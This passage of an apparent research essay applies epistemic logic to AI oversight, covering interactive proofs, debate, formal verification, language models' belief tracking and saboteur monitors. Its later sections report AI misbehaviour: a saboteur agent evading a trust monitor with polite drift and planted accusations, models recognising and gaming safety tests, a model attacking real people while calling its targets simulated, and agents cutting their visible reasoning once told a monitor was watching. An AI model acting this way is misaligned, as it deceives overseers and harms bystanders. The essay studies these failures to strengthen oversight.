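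Even with a reliable procedure, a "Yes" is only evidence, and the probability that the claim is true also depends on how probable it was beforehand. Halpern and Pucella consider a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable procedure. If the claim had at least a 1% chance of being true, a "Yes" raises this to at least 90%. But if only one in 10,000 of a system's claims is true, the same calculation gives about 9%. The overseer therefore needs some idea of how often the system submits false claims, and training can change that rate.

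Logical omniscience is also a problem in this probabilistic version. In an ordinary model, an overseer who can see n already knows whether it is prime, so she learns nothing from the test. Halpern and Pucella solve this by adding impossible worlds. In one world n is prime. In the others it is composite, and these worlds differ in how many choices of a would reveal that. A "Yes" then counts as evidence for the first world. Their measure of evidence assumes a fixed procedure, whereas interactive proofs let a limited verifier question the stronger party, which can give her guarantees.

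### Requiring some competence

Real overseers draw at least some obvious conclusions, and a useful model should include this. But requiring it can bring back logical omniscience. Suppose the overseer must believe everything that follows from her beliefs in one simple step. Every logical consequence of her beliefs can be reached by a chain of such steps, so she must believe them all. Philosophers call this the *collapse argument*.

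*An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (Soysal 2023) avoids the collapse with a time limit. The overseer believes φ if her procedure would answer "Yes" to φ within a short time, usually a few seconds. The worlds she considers possible are the ones that agree with her quick answers, and some of them are in fact impossible. She already believes that 38,624 is composite, even if she has never thought about it, because she can see at once that it is even. If she would need three weeks to decide whether 38,629 is prime, she has no belief about that yet.

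The limit exists because beliefs guide action. A baseball player who needs three hours to calculate where a ball will land cannot use the result to catch it. Soysal lets the limit vary with the context, so an overseer's limit could be the time she has for each review.

A time limit is also a better measure of difficulty than the length of a proof. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper proposed in 2019 that a consequence is trivial if a short enough chain of reasoning leads to it. A single multiplication refutes m, so ¬m is close to trivial by this standard. But the overseer has to find the factors before multiplying them.

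Soysal suggests representing competent reasoners by constraining the answers they would eventually give. For example, someone who would answer "Yes" to p and to q would also answer "Yes" to "p and q", though perhaps more slowly. If belief requires answering "Yes" within five seconds, and this person needs three seconds for each part and one to combine them, she needs seven seconds for "p and q". She therefore believes p and believes q, but not "p and q". The constraints don't make reasoners logically omniscient, because each step of reasoning takes time.

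The constraints are still too strong for the prime example. Let f stand for "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2⁶⁷ − 1", and suppose the overseer relies on a faulty table of primes. If someone asked her about each of the following statements separately, she would eventually answer "Yes" to all of them:

- m, because she finds the number in the table;
- f, because she can multiply;
- "f and m are not both true", because she knows that a prime has no such factors.

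The constraint on "and" requires her to answer "Yes" to "f and m" as well. Another of Soysal's constraints requires anyone who answers "Yes" to a statement to answer "No" to its negation, so she must answer "No" to "f and m are not both true". This contradicts her third answer. A model with these constraints therefore excludes an overseer who can multiply, understands prime numbers and trusts a faulty table.

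Such overseers exist. Asked about "f and m" together, a real overseer would do the multiplication, notice that the table is wrong and answer "No". Her separate answers do not combine because working on one question can change her answer to another. Soysal makes the constraints optional, so we can drop the one about "and", but the model would then no longer predict that she combines two conclusions she has already reached.

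### How to find out what an overseer believes

Parikh objects to starting with a logic that makes everyone omniscient and then weakening it. He thinks researchers must first say how they would measure what someone believes. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Parikh wrote in 2007, nobody knew whether it was true, even though mathematicians were certainly aware of it.

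He argues that computational difficulty doesn't explain ignorance about a single question either. A family of questions can be hard, such as "Is n prime?" for every n, but each question in it can be answered quickly by a procedure with the right answer built in. If m is not prime, a program that prints "No" answers "Is m prime?" immediately. So to say that this question is too hard for an overseer, we have to specify the procedure she uses.

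Parikh proposes to identify beliefs through choices. Suppose a person plans to do one thing if φ is true and another if it is not. If she does the first, she counts as believing φ. An overseer might plan to approve work if it is correct and reject it otherwise, and her approval would then show that she believes the work is correct. This definition suits RLHF, which rewards a system based on such choices.

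But choices also depend on what people want. Someone who says it is raining and leaves without an umbrella may not mind getting wet. An overseer may approve a change she has doubts about because a deadline is near. Her approval is poor evidence of her belief, but it still earns the system its reward. X_O p also covers this case if it is understood as "her procedure returns approval", though it is then not strictly a claim about belief.

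An observable procedure partly meets Parikh's demand for a measurement, and it makes definite predictions. For example, the search for divisors up to one million will accept 2⁶⁷ − 1 and reject 2⁶⁷ + 1, which is divisible by 3. But until someone specifies the procedure, the algorithmic approach is compatible with any pattern of answers. KD45 needs only the overseer's arrows to make predictions, but those predictions are reliable only where the reasoning is easy. It is adequate for an overseer who sees an error message and concludes that the installation failed. But it also predicts that a reviewer with ten minutes to find a subtle fault in a long program will succeed whenever the code and what she knows imply that the fault is there.

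If the overseer is a program, developers can run it on any claim they like. They can test a human overseer by mixing known falsehoods into the claims she reviews and counting how many she approves. Both methods measure the overseer's error rate only on falsehoods the developers thought of. A system that searches for claims the overseer will wrongly accept may find ones on which the error rate is much higher, as it is for the divisor search on 2⁶⁷ − 1.

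## Weak verifiers and strong provers in interactive proofs

An overseer would be safer if her errors were limited no matter what the system submitted. Complexity theorists have studied such limits since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* with limited computing power that a statement is true. The verifier can ask questions and toss coins. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They compared an ordinary proof to a book, which has to answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to a lecture, where the audience can ask questions.

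An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, the prover can convince the verifier with very high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can convince her, except with very low probability.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know anything about it. She only has to trust her own coin tosses.

### Asking a question she can already answer

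Yiting Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, poses a puzzle that shows how this can work. A colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to her, and a second person wants to convince her that their colours differ. In the usual solution, she puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. The second person can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same.

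A protocol for graphs uses the same trick. A *graph* is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A system can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renumbering. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because two graphs with 50 points have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renumberings to rule out. Nobody knew how to write a short proof for every non-isomorphic pair when *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) described the following protocol.

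1. The overseer tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the system.
2. The system says which graph she started from.
3. She checks the answer against her coin.

She does this k times and accepts the claim only if every answer is right. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough system can always tell which one she chose. If they are isomorphic, each renumbered graph is equally likely to have come from either, so it contains no information about her coin flip. The system then passes with probability 1/2ᵏ, however powerful it is. This is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and less than one in a million for twenty.

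The system must not see the coin tosses, or it could pass every time. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the graphs are isomorphic, since the system may be too weak to tell them apart.

### A bound on false belief

Let p stand for "the graphs are not isomorphic", and suppose that the overseer believes p exactly when the system passes. Soundness then means:

*If p is false, the probability of B_O p is at most 1/2ᵏ, whatever strategy the system follows.*

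Oversight needs this property because it limits how often the overseer believes something false (B_O p ∧ ¬p), whether the system is lying or honestly mistaken, and doesn't require anyone to find out the system's beliefs or goals. It is a probabilistic counterpart of ⟨O⟩¬(B_O p ∧ ¬p), the guarantee that the overseer can avoid falsely believing p whatever the system does.

Training involves many attempts, so even a small error rate matters. If a system submits a million false claims and each faces twenty rounds, there is a 61% chance that at least one passes. With forty rounds, the chance falls to about one in a million. A lucky pass also gives training no useful strategy to reinforce, because the same approach has no better chance next time. By contrast, a system that discovers an overseer's blind spot can exploit it repeatedly.

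The verifier cannot reduce the chance of accepting a falsehood to zero without losing most of the benefit of interaction. Goldreich and colleagues note that an interactive proof that never accepts a falsehood can establish only statements that also have short written proofs. They also distinguish proofs from *arguments*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. An overseer who relies on an argument therefore needs to be right about what the system can compute.

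### Why ordinary knowledge does not fit

Under S5, the overseer would have no reason to run the protocol. The two graphs are in front of her, so she would already know whether p is true, just as she would know whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Goldwasser and colleagues objected in 1985 that existing models of knowledge gave every participant infinite computing power, and they proposed treating knowledge as relative to computing resources.

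*Relative Knowledge and Belief* (Fischer and Zuck, 1987) develops a logic along these lines. Its main example is a protocol in which a system shows that it knows a square root of y *modulo* n, meaning a number whose square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by n. In practice n is a product of two large primes, and finding such roots is believed to be hard. To show the steps with small numbers, let n be 77 and y be 23. The system knows the root 10, since 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77.

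1. The system picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The overseer tosses a coin and asks for a root of either 25 or 25 × 23.
3. The system answers 5 to the first question or 5 × 10 = 50 to the second.
4. She squares the answer and compares remainders. For the second question, 50² and 25 × 23 both leave 36.

A system that could answer both questions could recover the root by dividing 50 by 5. A system that cannot compute the root can therefore prepare for only one of them, so it passes each round with probability at most one half.

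Fischer and Zuck give five reasons why the ordinary operator K cannot describe what happens here:

- K applies to statements, but the system knows a value, and several values would do.
- Since y and n determine the roots, every agent counts as knowing them.
- The system may know this root by accident, perhaps because it chose 10 and squared it, without being able to find roots in general.
- The overseer ends up with high confidence, not certainty.
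- She doesn't know which strategy the system follows, and she has no probabilities for the possible strategies.

Their solution resembles algorithmic knowledge. An agent has *relative knowledge* of a value if a particular efficient procedure can produce it from what the agent has seen. The procedure may answer "?" but must never be wrong. *Relative belief* allows a limited probability of error. Axiom 4 fails for procedures that toss coins, because an agent may be unable to work out how often its own procedure succeeds, so it may not know what it knows.

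They then express soundness as a nested formula. Suppose the system has passed t rounds, and let r mean "a square root of y":

*B_O K_A r, with confidence 1 − δ for B_O and probability 1 − ε for K_A, where δ × ε = 1/2ᵗ*

After twenty rounds, δ and ε can both be 1/1,024. The overseer is then about 99.9% confident that the system can produce a root at least 99.9% of the time. This confidence is measured over all runs of the protocol, including those that end in rejection. A system without the root may still pass by chance, and whenever it does, her belief is false.

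This formula has depth 2, like the earlier failure in which the overseer was wrong about the system's mind. Here she can guard against such a mistake without looking inside the system, because only a system that has the root can pass reliably. The method works when knowing something means being able to produce something checkable. It would not reveal whether an agent believes its software works, since the agent can answer questions about working software without holding that belief.

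In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) defined interactive proofs using a related notion, *practical knowledge*, which suits agents with limited computing power. Like Fischer and Zuck, they left open how to find a formula for zero knowledge.

### Zero knowledge, and whether anyone needed the logic

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Many ordinary proofs reveal more than that. For example, a person can prove that 26,781 is not prime by pointing out that it equals 113 × 237, but this also reveals two of its factors.

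Cryptographers define zero knowledge with a *simulator*, an efficient program that produces conversations without the prover's help. If no efficient test can distinguish these conversations from real ones, the verifier gained nothing from the real one that she could not have computed herself. In the square-root protocol, a simulator can do this without the root by choosing a question and an answer first, then working backwards to an opening number that fits.

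Over twenty years later, Halpern, Pass and Raman gave the missing formula in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (2009). Yiting Wang explains it in terms of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a square root. Under the formula, if the verifier knows at the start that she will be able to solve such a problem with probability λ after talking to the prover, then she can already solve it at the start with almost the same probability. A proof is zero-knowledge if and only if this holds for every such problem and every efficient strategy the verifier might use. Half of the argument is that if the proof is zero-knowledge, she can run the simulator instead of talking to the prover and apply her method to the conversation it produces.

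The formula defines precisely what "learning nothing" means, and the earlier work separated knowing that a root exists from being able to find one. But the protocols could be designed without the logic. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1987) presented a scheme in which people prove who they are by demonstrating what they know. According to Fischer and Zuck, Feige, Fiat and Shamir called the notion of knowledge "very fuzzy" and gave a formal definition that did not explicitly refer to it. The 2009 formula holds for exactly the protocols that already satisfied the simulator definition, so it could not change which ones were secure. Zero knowledge is also less useful than soundness for most oversight, because an overseer usually wants to learn more than that a claim is true.

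### Debate before a weaker judge

These protocols rely on mathematical structure that most work an overseer judges lacks. She can renumber a graph at random, but there is no similar operation for a research report. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *AI debate* for such cases in 2018. One system, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones. A second system, Bob, challenges one of these, and Alice breaks it down in turn. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide.

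The original theory assumed that Bob could always find the false part of a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Alice breaks an easy question into claims so hard that Bob cannot find the flaw, even if he knows there is one. In the paper's protocol, Bob instead assigns probabilities to her claims. But the protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

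*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee. Bob only has to understand the argument's structure and no longer has to find the flaw. In the paper's example, Alice defends a statistical assumption that the judge would accept if most of the relevant papers were correct and supported it. If there are 99 papers and the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 are correct and support it, so Bob can work out how many false entries Alice's list must contain.

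| Papers Alice lists as supporting the claim | False entries if the claim is false | Chance of finding one with a single random check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% |
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| 99 | At least 50 | At least 51% |

An argument that relies on 50 papers is fragile, because one mistake can reverse the conclusion. Li and colleagues measure fragility by *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. In this example, ρ is one divided by the guaranteed chance in the last column, so it is 50 for the first row and about 3.9 for the second. For other ways of combining claims, Bob can solve an optimisation problem to find ρ and how often to check each claim. The rules set a limit on ρ, and Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds it.

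With a limit of ρ and d levels of claims, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this bound is 1 in 64. But an honest Alice who has suitable arguments never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. About 293 repetitions catch a false claim with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would require 99³, or 970,299, judgements. The guarantee holds for each individual claim, and each debater can follow the honest strategy without predicting what the other will do. Li and colleagues also prove that, in general, no protocol that uses the judge only as a source of answers can need substantially fewer judgements.

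Their guarantee requires true claims to have robust arguments that Alice can find. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the claim is true but she cannot defend it with this list under a limit of 4. Arguments that need every step to be right are the most fragile, since ρ then equals the number of steps.

The assumption about the judge matters more for the gap between truth and belief. At the lowest level, the model *defines* a claim as true if the human judge would accept it, so B_O p and p cannot differ there. If the judge accepts a forged dataset as genuine, the debate can reach a false conclusion even though both debaters follow the rules. The theorem ensures that the final verdict agrees with the judge's simple judgements, but not that those judgements are correct.

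Experiments offer some support for using two debaters. In *consultancy*, a simpler arrangement, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. Most people who rely on a single model's answer are in the same position as these judges, and an ordinary conversation with the model has no soundness guarantee.

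### Machine-checked proofs

One wrong step can invalidate a whole mathematical proof, and this fragility matters for debate. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew them because a single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and invalidated two others that relied on a related construction, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

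A *proof assistant* is software that can check every step of a proof. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a small core program called the *kernel* decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that people can also export proofs and check them independently. If the kernel works correctly, it accepts a formal statement only when the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the stated assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof or why. Unlike the graph protocol, this requires no questions or coin tosses, because the prover writes out the whole proof in advance.

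Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No mathematician can check every result that new work depends on, so people tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can rely on the result wherever it appeared.

The overseer still has to judge whether the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Suppose a system has to prove that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime and defines "prime" as "not divisible by any smaller number from 2 to one million". The claim is true under this definition, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. The overseer would be wrong to conclude that the number is prime in the usual sense. If the system expected her to make this mistake, its report would be a half-truth, and checking the proof would not expose it.

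The system may also write the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof. An overseer can write the statement herself or test the system's definitions on cases she understands. For example, testing 1,000,003 × 1,000,003 would expose the faulty definition, which would count it as prime. Such testing is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it depends on her choosing a case that exposes the fault.

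The same problem arises with software. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof shows that a program meets its formal specification. If a specification required only that decompressing a file restore the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

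## How language models handle other agents' beliefs

Half-truths and flattery both depend on what the system believes about the overseer's beliefs. When the system is a language model, a formula such as B_A B_O p describes something real only if the model distinguishes the facts from the overseer's opinion of them. Researchers have looked for that distinction in models' answers and in the activations that produce them.

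### Stated beliefs that are false

In the easiest test, a user writes "I believe that p" and then asks whether she believes that p. The right answer is yes, even if p is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) includes questions like this in KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and reports results for 15 models. The models scored 86% on scenarios with true statements. They recognised a user's own false belief in only 54.4% of cases, compared with 80.7% when the false belief was someone else's, as in "James believes that p". An overseer who talks to a system is in the user's position, so the models did worse on the beliefs that matter more for oversight. They were also weak on nested sentences such as "James knows that Mary knows that p", which implies p by two applications of axiom T.

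The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Random guessing would score above 14.4%, so DeepSeek R1's errors must have been systematic.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) describes models that override a user's stated belief because they fact-check the claim inside it. Such a model has likely answered a question about p when the user asked about B_O p. The study replaced "believe" with 18 different verbs and compared instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking, and it concludes that success depends on the phrasing. The human simulator makes the reverse error by reporting what the overseer believes when she has asked about the facts. Overriding a user's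 belief also differs from flattery, since a flatterer would have agreed with the user.

A low score on KaBLE does not show that a model fails to represent the user's belief. Suppose an overseer writes, "I believe the software is installed. Do I believe that?" An engineer who replied "No, the installation failed" would get the question wrong, but might understand what the overseer believes and think the correction is more useful.

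### Beliefs that a model has to work out

Overseers seldom state their beliefs, so a system usually has to infer them from what the overseer has seen. Psychologists test this ability in children with *false-belief tasks*. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Sally is in the same position as the overseer at w3, who did not see the error message.

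Early results for language models were mixed. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children, while Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to the stories made models fail. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that sensitivity to what a character could know increased with model size. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that models had reached adult human performance on nested beliefs (cited in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025).

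A model that scores well may be reasoning about beliefs or recognising a familiar kind of story. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tries to distinguish the two with puzzles from dynamic epistemic logic. In one puzzle, ten gymnasts each learn which of the others reached a final, but not whether they did themselves. The coach announces that at least one of them did, then asks everyone in repeated rounds whether they know their own result. Suppose you are a gymnast who knows of exactly one finalist among the others, and in the first round she says she knows her result. If you were a finalist too, she would have known that and could not have been sure about herself, so you did not reach the final.

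A model that has learned the shortcut for this kind of puzzle only has to count. If the coach announces that there are at least q finalists and you see k of them, you can first work out your own result in round k − q + 2. You are not a finalist if the finalists you see already knew their results in the previous round. Otherwise, you are.

Gabay and colleagues moved the puzzles from classic settings, such as children with muddy foreheads, to four new ones, including the gymnasts. They also let each agent see a random selection of the others, whereas usually everyone sees everyone else. The shortcut then fails, and a model has to track what each agent can rule out. A program that eliminates possible worlds supplied the correct answers. The models answered each of the 1,400 puzzles at the moment when the right answer changed from "I don't know" to "Yes" or "No".

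Most of the models in the main analysis solved the puzzles with full views in both classic and new settings, so they had not just memorised the muddy children puzzle. With partial views, every model's accuracy dropped sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in all settings. GPT-5-nano did better on the classic stories, and GPT-5 did better on the new ones, perhaps because the classic stories suggested a solution that no longer applied.

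Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models matched puzzles to familiar patterns more than they reasoned about what others knew. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the puzzles with partial views are also harder. Each includes an announcement that at least eight of ten agents have some property, which leaves 56 possible worlds. That is few for a program but a lot to keep track of in prose. The setting also affected GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano differently, which is stronger evidence because the setting doesn't change the logic.

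Oversight resembles the harder version of the puzzles. The agent sees the machine, the overseer sees the log, and a colleague may warn her without the agent knowing. But the puzzles leave out private messages, changes of mind and deception, all of which matter in oversight. Much stronger models have also replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the older models' scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

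### Reading another agent's belief from a network

A model could represent someone's belief correctly and still give a wrong answer about it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) therefore looked inside a small model, Mistral-7B, while it read short stories about people's beliefs. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model then reads a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk".

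Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. One set of probes classified whether the statement was true in the story, and another classified whether Noor believed it. Because every story had both versions, a probe on a head that carried only the facts would predict Noor's belief correctly just half the time. Probes on most heads were no more accurate than that. But a group of heads in the middle layers gave over 80% accuracy, and some single heads carried both the facts and her belief.

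Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information by adding directions taken from the probes to its activations while it answered questions about what the character believed.

| Change to the activations | Correct when she saw the change | Correct when she missed it | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| A random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
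| Away from "true in the story" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "she believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last change doubled the model's accuracy on false beliefs. It also made the model worse on true beliefs, so part of the effect may be a general push towards treating the character as mistaken. Such a push cannot explain the whole effect, because the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. The useful direction marked a conflict between Noor's belief and the facts, written here as B_O p ∧ ¬p. Adding the direction for her belief alone did not help.

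In the same table of results, GPT-4 without any such changes scored 98% when it had to infer a character's false belief from what the character saw, but 53% when it had to infer one from what the character did. This gap matters for predicting how a system will read its overseer, because the system often has to infer the overseer's beliefs from actions. Approvals and rejections may be all it learns about the overseer.

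The experiment also cannot separate p from B_A p. Zhu and colleagues interpret the first set of probes as reading the model's own belief. But the story gives the model all the facts, so "true in the story", "what the model believes" and "what a perfectly informed observer would believe" have the same value in every example. Separating them requires cases where the model itself is wrong. Shiller raised this difficulty for reporters trained on a system's internal state, and research on lie detectors faces it too. The probes for Noor's belief are less affected, because they pick out something that differs from the facts. Still, the stories share a template, so a probe could rely partly on the sentence about whether she saw the swap.

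### Small networks trained on interacting agents

For a language model, nobody can write down the correct internal state to compare with the activations. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Beliefs in Feedback* by training small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on data whose source they know exactly. The data comes from two simple machines that take turns. Each has a few hidden states and takes the other's output as its next input. The transformer receives only the sequence of outputs and learns to predict the next one.

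To predict well, an observer has to estimate the hidden states of both machines. She could assign a probability to every combination of the two states, or keep a separate estimate for each machine. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that separate estimates lose no information if the machines start out independent and the observer sees every output. They are also much smaller. In a version with five agents passing messages in a ring, the joint estimate has 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while the separate estimates need 5 × 8 = 40.

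The trained networks used a separate estimate for each machine. Linear probes recovered each machine's ideal estimate from its own *subspace* (a set of directions in the activations) with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. In networks trained on three to five agents, a joint representation would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many components as the networks used.

Ehrlich and colleagues next replaced the estimate for one machine with an estimate from a different sequence and left the other machine's estimate unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict from the altered estimates. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. This kind of editing did not work well for some other processes.

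The separation also breaks down when the data are *coarse-grained*, here by hiding one machine's outputs. If an observer sees only the first machine and it does something unusual, either the second machine sent it an unusual signal or the first machine was already in an unusual state. Evidence for one explanation is evidence against the other, so the observer can no longer estimate the two machines separately. In the experiment, the ideal estimate grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The number of components that captured 95% of the variation in the networks' activations rose from 16 to 27 on average, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

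The training data of language models often omit the evidence behind people's judgments. A transcript may include an overseer's verdict without the log she read or the conversation that made her suspicious. Training on such transcripts may lead a model to mix its estimate of the overseer's beliefs with its estimate of the facts, which would make either estimate harder to read or change separately.

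There are other reasons not to extend the result to large models. "Belief" in this study means an ideal observer's probabilities for a machine's hidden state, and the machines have no beliefs about each other. The subspace for one machine therefore represents a depth-1 belief about that machine. An overseer's beliefs would be part of her hidden state, so a similar subspace could in principle represent B_A B_O p, but these experiments included no such nested beliefs. The probes also needed the correct estimates as training labels, which nobody has for a real overseer. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as agents in feedback, sometimes in several ways. Even a clean division into subspaces therefore would not show that the network represents the agents a person would recognise.

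*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) presents evidence that a language model distinguishes belief from reality by how it routes information through one shared slot, and that nested beliefs reuse the slot for simple ones. If this holds generally, an overseer who searches for a separate direction that represents "the system believes that the overseer believes that p" may not find one, even in a model that handles such beliefs correctly.

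### Adding the logic from outside

A separate program can do some of the belief tracking that a language model does unreliably. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues improved language models' answers to false-belief questions by maintaining an explicit graph of what each character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. They argued that making models larger would not be enough to give them this ability. The later results on model size are evidence against a strong version of that claim, but the failures with partial views suggest that a reliable record could still help. Gabay and colleagues propose testing models that keep such a record in external memory.

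Modal Logic Neural Networks, the system that looked for a saboteur among six negotiating agents, uses the logic to monitor a conversation. The text classifier's support score is a lower bound on an agent's commitment to the claim that the budget is fair, and one minus its contradiction score is an upper bound. If an agent's statements score 0.9 for support and 0.8 for contradiction, the lower bound is 0.9 and the upper bound is 0.2, so no degree of commitment can satisfy both. The system then lowers the other agents' trust in that agent.

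The polite saboteur described earlier appeared in one of three scenarios that Sulc and Naddour tested, with 15 runs of each.

| Saboteur's behaviour | Full system | Language model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Changes position openly | 15 | 15 |
| Drifts politely while an honest agent sounds aggressive | 12 | 3 |
| Inserts text that accuses an honest agent | 15 | 5 |

In the other two scenarios, the classifier alone also did as well as the full system. The design does protect against the inserted accusations. Each agent's score depends only on its own statements, so an attacker can lower its own score but not anyone else's. Sulc and Naddour designed all three scenarios themselves, and the counts do not measure how often the method would catch a saboteur in practice.

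The method tests whether an agent's statements are coherent, not whether they are true, by checking for something like a violation of axiom D. A saboteur that calls an unfair budget fair in all twelve rounds never contradicts itself, so it would keep everyone's trust. Consistent lies like this are the ones that most concern an overseer. An honest agent that changes its mind after finding a mistake, however, looks incoherent. In one run, the saboteur began to support the budget in round 9. Its trust score stayed at 0.009 with the default settings but recovered when the system considered only the last four rounds. The shorter window is fairer to honest agents that change their minds, but it also lets a saboteur regain trust by behaving well for a few rounds.

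### Being tested as a belief about the overseer

Some of a system's most important beliefs about its overseer are about what she is doing. Let t stand for "this task is a test". *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise when t is true. A model may state this recognition in its output or reasoning, or the recognition may show only in the model's activations (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

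The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that when it tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also gives this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

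The logic helps to state what the 96% figure means. A model that considers a test possible satisfies ¬B_A ¬t, which means that at least one of its arrows leads to a world where t is true. This is much weaker than B_A t, the belief that it is being tested, and weaker still than acting on that belief. Anthropic's own audits were stricter, counting only transcripts where internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests, so they cannot be combined. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

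A belief in t can also be false. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, giving invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its remark that "this is only a test" is then poor evidence of B_A t, because the remark may be an excuse for something it would have done anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

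Other beliefs concern what the overseer can see. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. If a model with that belief can also predict what the overseer will conclude from a sentence, it has a belief about what she will believe (B_A B_O p). OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Because the experimenters changed what they told the agents about the monitor, this is better evidence that beliefs about oversight affect behaviour than a count of how often a model mentions being tested.

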